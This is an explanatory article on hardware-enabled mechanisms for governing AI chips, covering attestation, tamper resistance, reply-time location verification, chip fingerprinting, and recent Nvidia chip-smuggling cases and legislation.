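# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for verifying and securing AI systems

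## What the mechanisms are and what they are built from

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function secured by hardware that serves a policy goal, such as reporting where an AI chip is, recording how much work it has done, or stopping it when a licence runs out. An AI chip is a processor made for training or running large AI models; the usual example is a data-centre graphics processor such as Nvidia's H100. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes network cards and switches in its definition as well as chips. The definition does not require new hardware, because a change to the firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that controls its hardware, can be enough if the chip already has the right security features.

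Consumer devices have had such functions for years. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives several examples. The iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a component called a trusted platform module to prevent cheating. The games are the closest parallel to AI governance, because the player owns the machine and may also be the one cheating. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most past work on chip security protected the user against outsiders. A regulator has to allow for a user who attacks the hardware and has physical access to it.

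### Why proposals start from chips

Because chips are physical objects, access to them is easier to restrict than access to datasets or algorithms, which anyone can copy and send around the world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual argument that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Outsiders can find large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity; governments can withhold advanced chips; and the number of arithmetic operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. In The Next Web (2024), Haydn Belfield, a co-lead author of a report by a Cambridge team, adds that very few firms make the hardware. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies key manufacturing equipment. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate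 that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

These advantages may not last. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have begun their own chip projects, and Ansari treats the present concentration of manufacturing as a temporary opportunity. Better algorithms and faster chips also reduce the hardware needed for a given capability, so chip counts become a less reliable guide to risk.

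Demand for these mechanisms comes from rules that governments cannot easily check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Both relied on the developers' own figures, and Ansari finds no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the US or the UK. Export controls are similarly hard to check once chips have been sold. The CNAS working paper recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

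In the 1990s the US National Security Agency tried to put policy into hardware with the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a built-in back door to voice messages. Objections over privacy and weak security kept it from wide use, and later authors cite it as the design to avoid. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) recommended work on security features for AI chips as one way for developers to make claims that others could check. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, introduced the term "on-chip governance" and argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had much of the required functionality. In the same year Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed two specific designs: chips that can form only a fixed cluster, and chips that need a renewable licence. The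 report by O'Gara and colleagues came out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, and became a spotlight talk at a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

### Evidence, alerts and limits

Hardware-enabled mechanisms serve several different purposes. Some produce evidence, such as a signed record of how long a chip has run. Others raise an alert when a chip's behaviour differs from what its owner declared. A third group acts on the chip directly, either to enforce a limit, such as by slowing the chip when its licence expires, or to protect a secret, such as by keeping a model's weights (the numbers set during training) encrypted.

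Researchers classify these mechanisms in several ways. CNAS separates "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that someone else can check, from "operating licences", which enforce a rule. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. That list is broader than the definition above because it includes cloud companies' billing records and identity checks on customers, neither of which needs special chip functions.

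Mechanisms that provide evidence, raise alerts or enforce limits differ in who has to act afterwards and in the consequences of an error. Evidence is useful only if an official reads it, and an alert only if someone has the authority to investigate. A limit works with nobody present, which makes it attractive where inspectors have no access, but a fault then directly affects the operator. Suppose that one chip in 10,000 gives a false alarm on any given day. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce ten false alarms daily. Handling these as alerts would take some staff time, but if each one triggered an automatic shutdown, they could interrupt a training run ten times a day. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern, without these figures, about enclosures that react to tampering.

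Another advantage of functions that protect secrets is that chip owners want them. AI developers have asked for stronger hardware security to guard their models, and the CNAS working paper notes that research on such security would also strengthen governance mechanisms.

### The components

Almost every design depends on digital signatures. A device generates two very large, mathematically related numbers, called a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. From a message and the private key the device computes a third number, the signature:

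signature = Sign(private key, message)

Anyone with the public key can then run a check that gives only yes or no:

Verify(public key, message, signature)

Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key, or produce a valid signature without the private key, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. It does not hide the message, which requires encryption, or guarantee that the message is true.

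**Root of trust.** The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its device key, a private signing key unique to that chip. Every other security check depends on it, because an attacker who copied the key to a second machine could pass that machine off as the chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer chips that generate the key pair internally, so that no outside copy ever exists. They also see merit in a separate cryptographic module that does little beyond encrypting, decrypting, signing and checking signatures. Engineers could examine such a small module closely, and perhaps prove mathematically that some known classes of attack cannot succeed. AI hardware already has roots of trust; dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) compares those in Nvidia's Hopper chips, Google's TPU v5p and Microsoft's Cerberus system.

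**Secure boot.** When the chip powers on, code fixed at manufacture checks the maker's signature on the firmware before running it. If the check fails, the chip does not start. Firmware controls the meters, links and reports that a mechanism relies on, so an owner who could load altered firmware could alter all of them. Secure boot alone does not stop an owner from loading an old version of the firmware with a known flaw, because that version's signature is still valid.

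A **monotonic counter** is a stored number that can only increase. The chip rejects firmware with a version number lower than the counter, which prevents a return to older versions. The same comparison stops an owner from reusing an old licence. Keeping the number when the power goes off is difficult. Flash memory retains data without power, but it is slow and wears out with frequent writing, so it cannot record every operation of a fast chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the value at intervals, such as every hour, and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. For rare events, such as activating a licence, the chip could count by burning tiny fuses one at a time, which is hard to reverse.

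**Real-time clock.** A counter can record the order of events but not the time between them. A clock set to actual time lets a licence expire on a date, so a chip owner cannot stockpile licences and use them all at once. The owner can change the clock's speed by altering its temperature or supply voltage. The defence is to calibrate the clock continuously and to react protectively, such as by erasing keys, when the sensors detect something abnormal.

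A **secure meter** is a protected counter of chip activity, such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data moved or energy used. The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power, according to Ansari, but its designers intended those counters for debugging, and users can reset them. A secure meter must allow resets only under set conditions, such as a licence renewal. Even an accurate reading is only a proxy for how the chip was used. Clock cycles, for example, show how long a chip was busy, but not whether it was training a language model or simulating the weather.

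**Secure memory** stores keys, licences and counter values. It must keep its contents when power is lost, and only one designated component must be able to read or write them. A device's private key must stay secret. A licence issuer's public key need not be secret, but it must be impossible to replace, because a chip holding an attacker's public key would accept the attacker's licences.

A **trusted execution environment** is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or change. Cloud companies use it for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while it is being processed, whereas ordinary encryption protects data only in storage or in transit. A regulator could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. The extra encryption can slow the chip, and researchers have found leaks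 in existing products, often where the protected area shares fast memory with the rest of the processor. O'Gara and colleagues think a secure meter and a simple signing module might work just as well when the only task is counting operations.

### One attestation exchange

Attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, of the chip's identity and the firmware or software it is running. A verifier, such as a regulator, a chipmaker or another state, checks the statement. At the factory, the maker signs a certificate for each chip, a short document confirming that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model.

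1. The verifier generates a long random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip. Because the number is new, no recording of an earlier reply can contain it.
2. A protected part of the chip measures the firmware. It runs the code through a hash function, which turns an input of any size into a fingerprint of fixed length, often 256 bits. Altered firmware gives a different fingerprint.
3. The root of trust joins the challenge to the fingerprint and signs the two together with the device key.
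4. The chip returns the fingerprint, the signature and its certificate.
5. The verifier uses the maker's public key to check the certificate, and confirms that the maker has not withdrawn it. Next it uses the chip's public key, taken from the certificate, to check the signature over the fingerprint and the original challenge. Last, it looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved firmware versions.

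O'Gara and colleagues add a registry of public keys, which would let the verifier compare the reply with a record of who owns the chip.

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a device key certified by the maker signed this fingerprint after the challenge went out. To conclude that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, the verifier must also assume that the key has never left the chip and that the part that took the measurement measured the right thing. If someone has corrupted the signing module's input, the module will still put a valid signature on the false reading.

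Even when both assumptions hold, the reply does not prove where the chip is, although timing the reply can bound its distance. It also describes the chip at only one moment. It identifies the software that controls the chip, but not the model being trained, unless the designers extend the measurement to the workload. Approved firmware may contain an undiscovered flaw. Perhaps the most awkward gap for a regulator is that valid replies from a thousand declared chips are no evidence about an undeclared cluster elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting, and it is one reason they are interested in verifying which chips a cluster contains.

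*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) identifies two serious limits of current trusted execution environments. Their attestation depends on trusting the chip manufacturer, and they are not secure against physical attack. A manufacturer that issued false certificates or kept copies of device keys could defeat every check in the list, and buyers cannot easily inspect the chips themselves. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection between design and finished chip, which matters most where rival states would have to trust the same hardware.

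### Tampering

Physical attack needs its own vocabulary, because the strength of a mechanism depends on what happens when somebody opens the box.

A *tamper-evident* device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has broken into it, but does not stop the intrusion. A *tamper-resistant* device makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not all. A *tamper-responsive* device (O'Gara and colleagues say "tamper-respondent") detects the intrusion and reacts, for example by erasing its keys. Banks have long used a simple version, a computer in a steel case with a switch that wipes its memory when someone lifts the lid. *Tamper-proof* is the strongest term, and O'Gara and colleagues define it as impossible to tamper with given the skill and budget of any relevant attacker. An unchanged device can therefore stop being tamper-proof if a richer attacker takes an interest in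 it or laboratory equipment gets cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues report that the electron microscopes and ion beams that laboratories use to image and alter chips are getting cheaper.

A single product can combine several of these properties, and the right combination depends on what the chip is for. If a chip reports on its own use, a broken seal may be enough, because an inspector who finds it can discard the chip's reports and investigate. A seal is not enough for a chip that protects model weights, since the weights may already have been stolen by the time anyone finds it broken. Responsive designs avoid this delay, but most need a power source for their sensors, and they risk destroying a working device by mistake.

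### Three adversarial settings

The protection a mechanism needs depends on who might attack it and how much they fear discovery. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three contexts, which later authors have adopted.

In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. For example, a large cloud company that reports its training runs to its home country's regulator might want to understate a figure, but the fine and scandal would far outweigh any gain. Existing commercial security features, with ordinary audits, could plausibly be enough in this setting.

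In a *covertly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. Examples include a company that poses as an approved buyer and diverts chips to a forbidden destination, or a state that secretly exceeds an agreed limit while remaining in the agreement. Tamper evidence is effective against both if inspectors can visit. CNAS therefore recommends it as a promising next step where occasional physical inspection is possible.

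In an *openly adversarial* setting, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. An example would be a government that has seized a data centre full of foreign chips, or has withdrawn from a treaty, and has its best laboratories attack the chips. Seals that reveal tampering do not deter such an attacker, so a mechanism is useful only if it can resist the attack, or destroy what it protects, without outside help.

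Ansari instead groups adversaries by type (commercial actors, non-state groups and nation-states) and argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material. The argument is persuasive for states that want to stay in an agreement, or at least to look as if they do. It fails once a state no longer cares about being detected, so a treaty that relies on tamper evidence also needs a way to respond to open withdrawal.

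Both CNAS and its later working paper acknowledge that makers of commercial security features do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, so these features fall well short of what the harder settings require. Most of the required functionality already exists, but mostly without hardening against such an attacker. The 2024 report estimated that leading firms could close the gap with 18 months to four years of work, and Ansari, drawing on work by the same authors, adds another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

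Ansari rates the feasibility of mechanisms as "currently deployable" (working prototypes or products exist), "near-term" (engineering remains, but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible, with no working prototype) or "speculative". Metering inside the chip falls under "requires R&D", and the mechanisms that a treaty would most need are generally the least mature. Because manufacturers keep shipping chips without any of these functions, O'Gara and colleagues place particular value on mechanisms that can be added to chips already in use. One example is country-level location verification, which the CNAS working paper singles out as ready to implement immediately.

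## Estimating a chip's location from reply times

Export controls are hard to check after a sale, and a chip's internet address is weak evidence of its location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips behind internet addresses that databases place in China, although US rules tightly restrict exports of that chip there. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava added that the chips might be elsewhere, with their traffic only passing through China.

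Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly near it. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the standard reference on the method. It compares timing with satellite positioning and with positioning from phone masts and Wi-Fi, and rates timing the least precise of these but the hardest to falsify. Nvidia has since built a feature that estimates a chip's location from reply delays to Nvidia's servers (TRT World, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make location verification compulsory.

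### From a reply time to a distance

The procedure is an attestation exchange with a stopwatch. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, does the timing.

1. The landmark opens an encrypted connection to the chip, sends a fresh challenge and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The chip returns the challenge signed with its device key.
3. The landmark notes the time of arrival and checks the signature. The interval between the two times is the round-trip time.
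4. The landmark repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time, since queues in the network lengthen some replies.
5. It converts the shortest time into a maximum distance. On a map this gives a disc centred on the landmark.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie where all the discs overlap.

Based partly on interviews with seven professors, an undated implementation plan also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests about 20 repetitions. It also notes that most AI chips cannot run such a protocol on their own, so the server's ordinary processor has to handle the connection. The design must ensure that this processor can only pass on signed messages, never produce them.

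Let T be the shortest round-trip time, v the signal speed, and p the least time that the chip needs to process the challenge. Then:

distance ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. The verifier may subtract p only if the designers can guarantee that no owner can make the chip sign in less than p. Without that guarantee, the verifier sets p to zero, and the disc is larger than necessary but still correct.

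Every other source of delay increases T and therefore enlarges the disc, whether it is a congested router, an indirect cable, a busy chip or an owner who deliberately holds replies back. To make a chip look closer than it is, the owner would need the reply to arrive before a signal could have travelled to the chip and back. Relaying the traffic through another computer near the landmark does not help, because only the chip can sign the new challenge, so the challenge must still reach the chip and the signature must still come back. Reply times can therefore provide evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but not that it is far away.

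Suppose an owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore, and its fastest reply takes 6 ms. If the processing time p is zero, the chip is within 300 × 6 / 2 = 900 km of Singapore at the speed of light in a vacuum, or within 600 km if the signal went through fibre. The verifier can rule out Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 ms through a vacuum or 26 ms through fibre.

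The same reply does not show that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, because even the smaller disc contains Singapore, most of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. To confirm the declared city, the verifier needs a landmark in or near it. A reply to that landmark within 1 ms would put the chip no more than 150 km away.

### Why some sites stay undecided

For export controls, the verifier only has to show that the chip is outside restricted territory, which Brass and Aarne treat as a separate and much easier problem than finding the chip. A single landmark is enough if the radius of its disc is smaller than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory. In Singapore the margin is wide, since even the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

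Near a border, there may be almost no margin for delay. Brass and Aarne give the example of Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdańsk can exclude Kaliningrad only if the reply arrives within 0.67 ms, if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 1 ms at the speed of light in fibre. Signing the challenge and passing through a few routers could take that long. If the reply takes 2 ms, the verifier cannot distinguish an honest chip in Gdańsk on a mediocre connection from a chip in Kaliningrad. Landmarks further away will rarely resolve this, because their signals usually pick up more unexplained delay.

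The result also depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Brass and Aarne used published network measurements to work through an example with a landmark in Osaka. The one-way time from a data centre in Tokyo was 4.665 ms, which at the speed of light in fibre limits the distance to 933 km and makes a location in China implausible. The time from Shanghai was 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, so the verifier could not rule out China and would investigate. If the verifier instead assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip rises to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so a chip that really was in Tokyo would fail the test by a few dozen kilometres.

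Brass and Aarne applied the speed of light in a vacuum to real ping times and estimated that nearby machines would reply too slowly to pass perhaps more than half the time. Exercises in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* also produced frequent false positives. Using the speed of light in fibre clears more honest chips, but it assumes that no owner sends the signal by a faster route, such as a radio or laser link. Brass and Aarne think that few owners would go to such lengths, and that records of the route would help to expose those who did. A regulator worried about a well-funded state can use the vacuum speed and pay for closer landmarks.

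O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the measurements cannot rule out a restricted location, a regulator should treat the chip as though it were there. The owner then gains nothing by slowing the replies. With a failure rate of one half, however, this rule would put many honest owners under suspicion. The implementation plan calls for comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging only a persistent pattern. Delay-based verification is therefore better suited to alerts than to automatic shutdown, unless the landmarks are close enough to make failures rare.

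### Placing and paying for landmarks

Brass and Aarne estimate that at most several dozen landmarks would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, each major city or subregion would need its own. Locating chips with good accuracy anywhere in the world takes more landmarks, but still fewer than 500, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

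Map distance is a poor guide for placing landmarks, because internet traffic often takes long detours. Brass and Aarne describe a possible route from Moscow to New York through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki that covers 11,050 km instead of about 7,500 km. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A round trip of 356 ms gives an upper bound on distance of more than 50,000 km, which doesn't rule out any location on Earth. Operators therefore need to measure actual delays before choosing landmark sites, and should prefer data centres with direct connections to the networks that chip owners use.

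Calibration can shrink the discs. In the implementation plan, landmarks ping one another across known distances, and a curve fitted to the results gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of observations below it. The resulting discs fit ordinary traffic much better, but they are no longer physical bounds. Even without cheating, about one pair in twenty is further apart than the curve allows, and an owner with a direct private fibre line may have less delay than the traffic used to fit the curve.

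Added delay can mislead methods that calculate a single most likely location. Brass and Aarne cite experiments from 2010 in which it moved the estimated location by up to 1,000 km, usually without being detected. Their defence is a hard limit on reply time, which is in effect a return to the distance bound. Calibrated estimates are useful for deciding which chips to investigate further, but a decision with legal consequences needs to be based on the distance bound.

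Brass and Aarne estimate that setting up the system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. They very tentatively estimate that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 50 servers would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over three years, so their total is plausible for a small network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a much higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million for firmware. They attribute it to Brass and Aarne, whose report does not contain it. A denser network would explain part of the gap, since 500 servers at Brass and Aarne's rates would cost $1 million to $3.25 million a year to run. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the revenue from the chips.

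Estimates of the time required also differ. Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but estimates that it would take two to four years. The work on the chip itself looks modest. Brass and Aarne expect that the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips could support the exchange after a firmware update. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think it would be much work for Nvidia.

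### Tests of accuracy

Few public results for this method concern AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype of a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100, but give no distances or error rates. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favours a legal requirement, also points to working prototypes on that chip. The prototypes are good evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange, but they don't show how often a regulator would get a usable location estimate.

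Alpay and Alpay (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented AI chips and other graphics processors from cloud providers and checked whether the machines were at the advertised sites, without special access or a key from the manufacturer. For each machine, they used reply times and the speed of signals in fibre to draw discs on a map showing how far away it could be. They then tested whether the true site and a set of decoy cities fell inside all the discs.

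| Machine | Landmarks with a reading | Radius of the tightest disc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 decoys rejected, 1 accepted |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the declared site; 11 of 11 decoys rejected |
| Nvidia B200 | 169, of which 1 discarded | 79 km | Within 44 km of the declared site; 11 of 11 decoys rejected |

Alpay and Alpay report rejecting nine of 11 decoys in the Sofia run, but their list contains only ten decoys and the true site. The one decoy they failed to reject was Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia. They ruled it out with other evidence, because the machine's traffic entered the internet in Sofia through a Bulgarian network operator. For the two later runs, they used RIPE Atlas, a public worldwide network of small measuring devices, or probes. Most of the improvement came from having more landmarks and, above all, a shorter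 distance to the nearest one.

One of the 169 probes in the B200 run reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, although its registered location was far away. That is physically impossible, so the registered location was presumably wrong. If Alpay and Alpay had accepted the reading, its small disc would not have overlapped the others, and no location on Earth would have fit all the readings. They instead looked for the region consistent with the largest number of readings, which excluded this probe. A regulator's network would need a similar rule, as well as landmarks with verified positions.

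The decoys were an easy test, however, because they were spread across the world. Those rejected in the Sofia run lay more than 3,000 km outside at least one disc. But export enforcement requires distinguishing nearby sites on opposite sides of a border. The best reading in the B200 run, 0.79 ms, gives 79 km at fibre speed but about 118 km at vacuum speed, which would not separate Gdańsk from Kaliningrad. Nobody in these runs tried to fake a location. The timed packets were ordinary network traffic to and from the host machine, so the experiment tested how well delays locate a server, not whether a particular AI chip had replied.

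Earlier work on ordinary computers found similar margins of error. The implementation plan cites a study that located computers to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved comparable precision in the United States using 450. Brass and Aarne mention a recent algorithm with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed. Accuracy of 100 km is more than enough to confirm that a chip is in a permitted country if it is well inside the border.

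### Proving which chip replied

The method assumes that the device key has never left the chip. With a copied key, a second machine could stay at the approved site and reply on time while the real chip worked elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues therefore say the method can succeed only if the key cannot be read from the chip. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents place the key on the chip's own silicon, so extracting it would take highly specialised tools. A state laboratory could have such tools.

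*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) therefore proposes identifying the chip by its physical irregularities instead of a stored secret. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike. In the paper's test program, threads (parallel strands of computation) in different parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip, so the recorded order serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint.

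Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many secret seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send the chip one unused seed and compare its response with the fingerprint stored for that seed. The owner could not replay an old response, because each seed would be used only once.

The experiment used 24 Nvidia H200 chips, rented through a cloud marketplace, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, eight runs formed the register and two served as later checks. The program assigned each check to the chip with the most similar registered fingerprint. It chose correctly 98.8% of the time from a single run, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. When it used the better match from two runs, it was correct every time, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

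With fingerprinting, a thief who copied a chip's device key would still have to reproduce the chip's physical behaviour, quickly and for a seed never used before. It is not known whether this is hard enough to stop a thief. Tee and Happel say that their method would need to be subjected to repeated attempts to break it, tested on far more chips, and shown to produce fingerprints that survive transport, restarts and changes of temperature. Their accuracy figures come from choosing among 24 registered chips, so a regulator would also need to know how often the system accepts an unregistered chip.

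Timing is a more serious obstacle because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the distance formula works only if the verifier can subtract nearly all of that as guaranteed processing time. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner could hide extra distance in any variation in the running time, or gain time by making the program run faster. Shortening the run by 1%, or 29 ms, could hide up to 4,350 km if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. For now it seems more practical to use fingerprints as a separate identity check and signed replies to measure distance, but the verifier then needs some other assurance that both came from the same machine.

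Registration would also take time. One check a day for five years would use 1,825 seeds. If each seed were run eight times during registration, as in the experiment, every chip would spend almost 12 hours running the program before sale. Less frequent checks would reduce this time proportionally.

Alpay and Alpay tried a related fingerprint, a map of how long each part of a processor takes to reach memory. The map barely changed during six hours at full load, and it distinguished two processors without error. But the processors were different products, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the result does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

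### Trustworthy landmarks and reachable chips

The landmark uses its own clock to measure the time between sending a request and receiving the chip's reply, so the chip does not need an accurate clock for this measurement. The landmark's clock must be accurate because a 1 ms error changes the distance bound by 150 km, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that restricts itself when it has not recently confirmed its location must also track the time since its last successful check.

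An attacker who took over a landmark could make it report false times. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker controlling one third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. The defences are largely conventional. Landmark servers can run only the necessary programs and sit in locked racks, and different operators can run different landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, adds signatures to the delay measurements and combines the measurements in a way that tolerates a large share of dishonest participants. Landmarks inside a restricted country would make the estimates more precise, but they would be within reach of the government most interested in corrupting them.

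Chip owners have a legitimate interest in how much a location check reveals. The usual arrangement reveals only the chip's rough distance from each landmark, and nothing about the computation on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version in which the chip starts the exchange, possibly without identifying itself, and calculates its own location. It could then sign a statement that it is in a permitted area without revealing where. Because the chip does the timing in this version, its clock and software must also be trustworthy.

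The landmarks also have to be able to reach the chip. Data centres normally block incoming pings from unknown sources, so owners would have to open a path for the landmarks. Some sites keep their machines off the internet, and O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with such sites as an open question. One solution would be to put a landmark inside the facility. Being close to the chips would make its measurements very precise, but inspectors would have to install it, seal it and make sure that nobody moved it along with the chips.

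Avellar and Grunewald note that the method cannot locate chips during shipping and storage, when they cannot reply and when a diversion is likely to begin. A chip that does not reply may be in a warehouse, under repair or in a smuggler's data centre. A registry of owners and declared sites makes it easier to tell these cases apart, particularly if owners must report resales and retirements. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing as a continuous first check and send inspectors, or ask for a live video tour, when something looks wrong. According to *5G CATS* (2026), an assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also pairs location checks with physical inspection.

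### Satellite signals

Satellite positioning is far more precise than estimates from reply times, with errors of about 3 to 100 metres in most cases. Ordinary GPS is unsuitable as proof of location because its civilian signals are not encrypted and can be imitated. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration in which researchers did this with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals also penetrate poorly into data centres.

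Authenticated services address the first problem. OSNMA, a service of the European satellite system Galileo, adds cryptographic proof of origin to navigation messages so that receivers can reject forged ones. O'Gara and colleagues name both OSNMA and STL (Satellite Time and Location), another service with better protection against imitation. For either service, the owner would probably have to install an antenna, and the operator of the scheme might have to pay for access. The site may also need a secure clock near the chip to detect the delay when someone records a genuine signal and replays it.

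Authentication protects the satellite signal only as far as the receiver. The receiver is separate from the chip, so a genuine signal does not prove that the chip is on the same site. Putting the receiver on the chip would avoid this problem, but Brass and Aarne doubt that the extra antennas or motion sensors used in spoofing-resistant designs would fit. It would be more realistic to place a sealed receiver beside the servers and have it also time replies from the chips over a short cable.

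Satellite positioning requires a lot of equipment for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, where a 6 ms reply time to Singapore already rules out China. It makes more sense in Gdańsk, where reply times might not distinguish two cities 100 km apart but a satellite fix easily could. O'Gara and colleagues and the implementation plan both treat satellite positioning mainly as a supplement for sites near restricted borders.

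*5G CATS* proposes to bound a chip's location using the timing of 5G mobile signals, and to add a dedicated chip that can act against a device outside its authorised region. Timing measurements from internet landmarks, by contrast, only produce a report, and an exporter, regulator or inspector has to decide how to respond.

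## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a complaint from the same month, in which prosecutors allege that an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that the equipment went from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, then on to China in unmarked boxes, and that about $510 million of it reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that replica servers were used to deceive inspectors.

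In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals over alleged shipments along similar routes, through Thailand and Malaysia. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* mentions charges against smuggling rings accused of trying to export more than $160 million of Nvidia chips. Senator Mike Rounds's office, citing other reports, counts at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

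Evidence from outside the courts covers much smaller amounts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. That figure is for purchases and does not show how much was smuggled. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had counted all its chips there. US authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of chips have reached Chinese buyers through third parties, but the largest published figures are still based on untested allegations.

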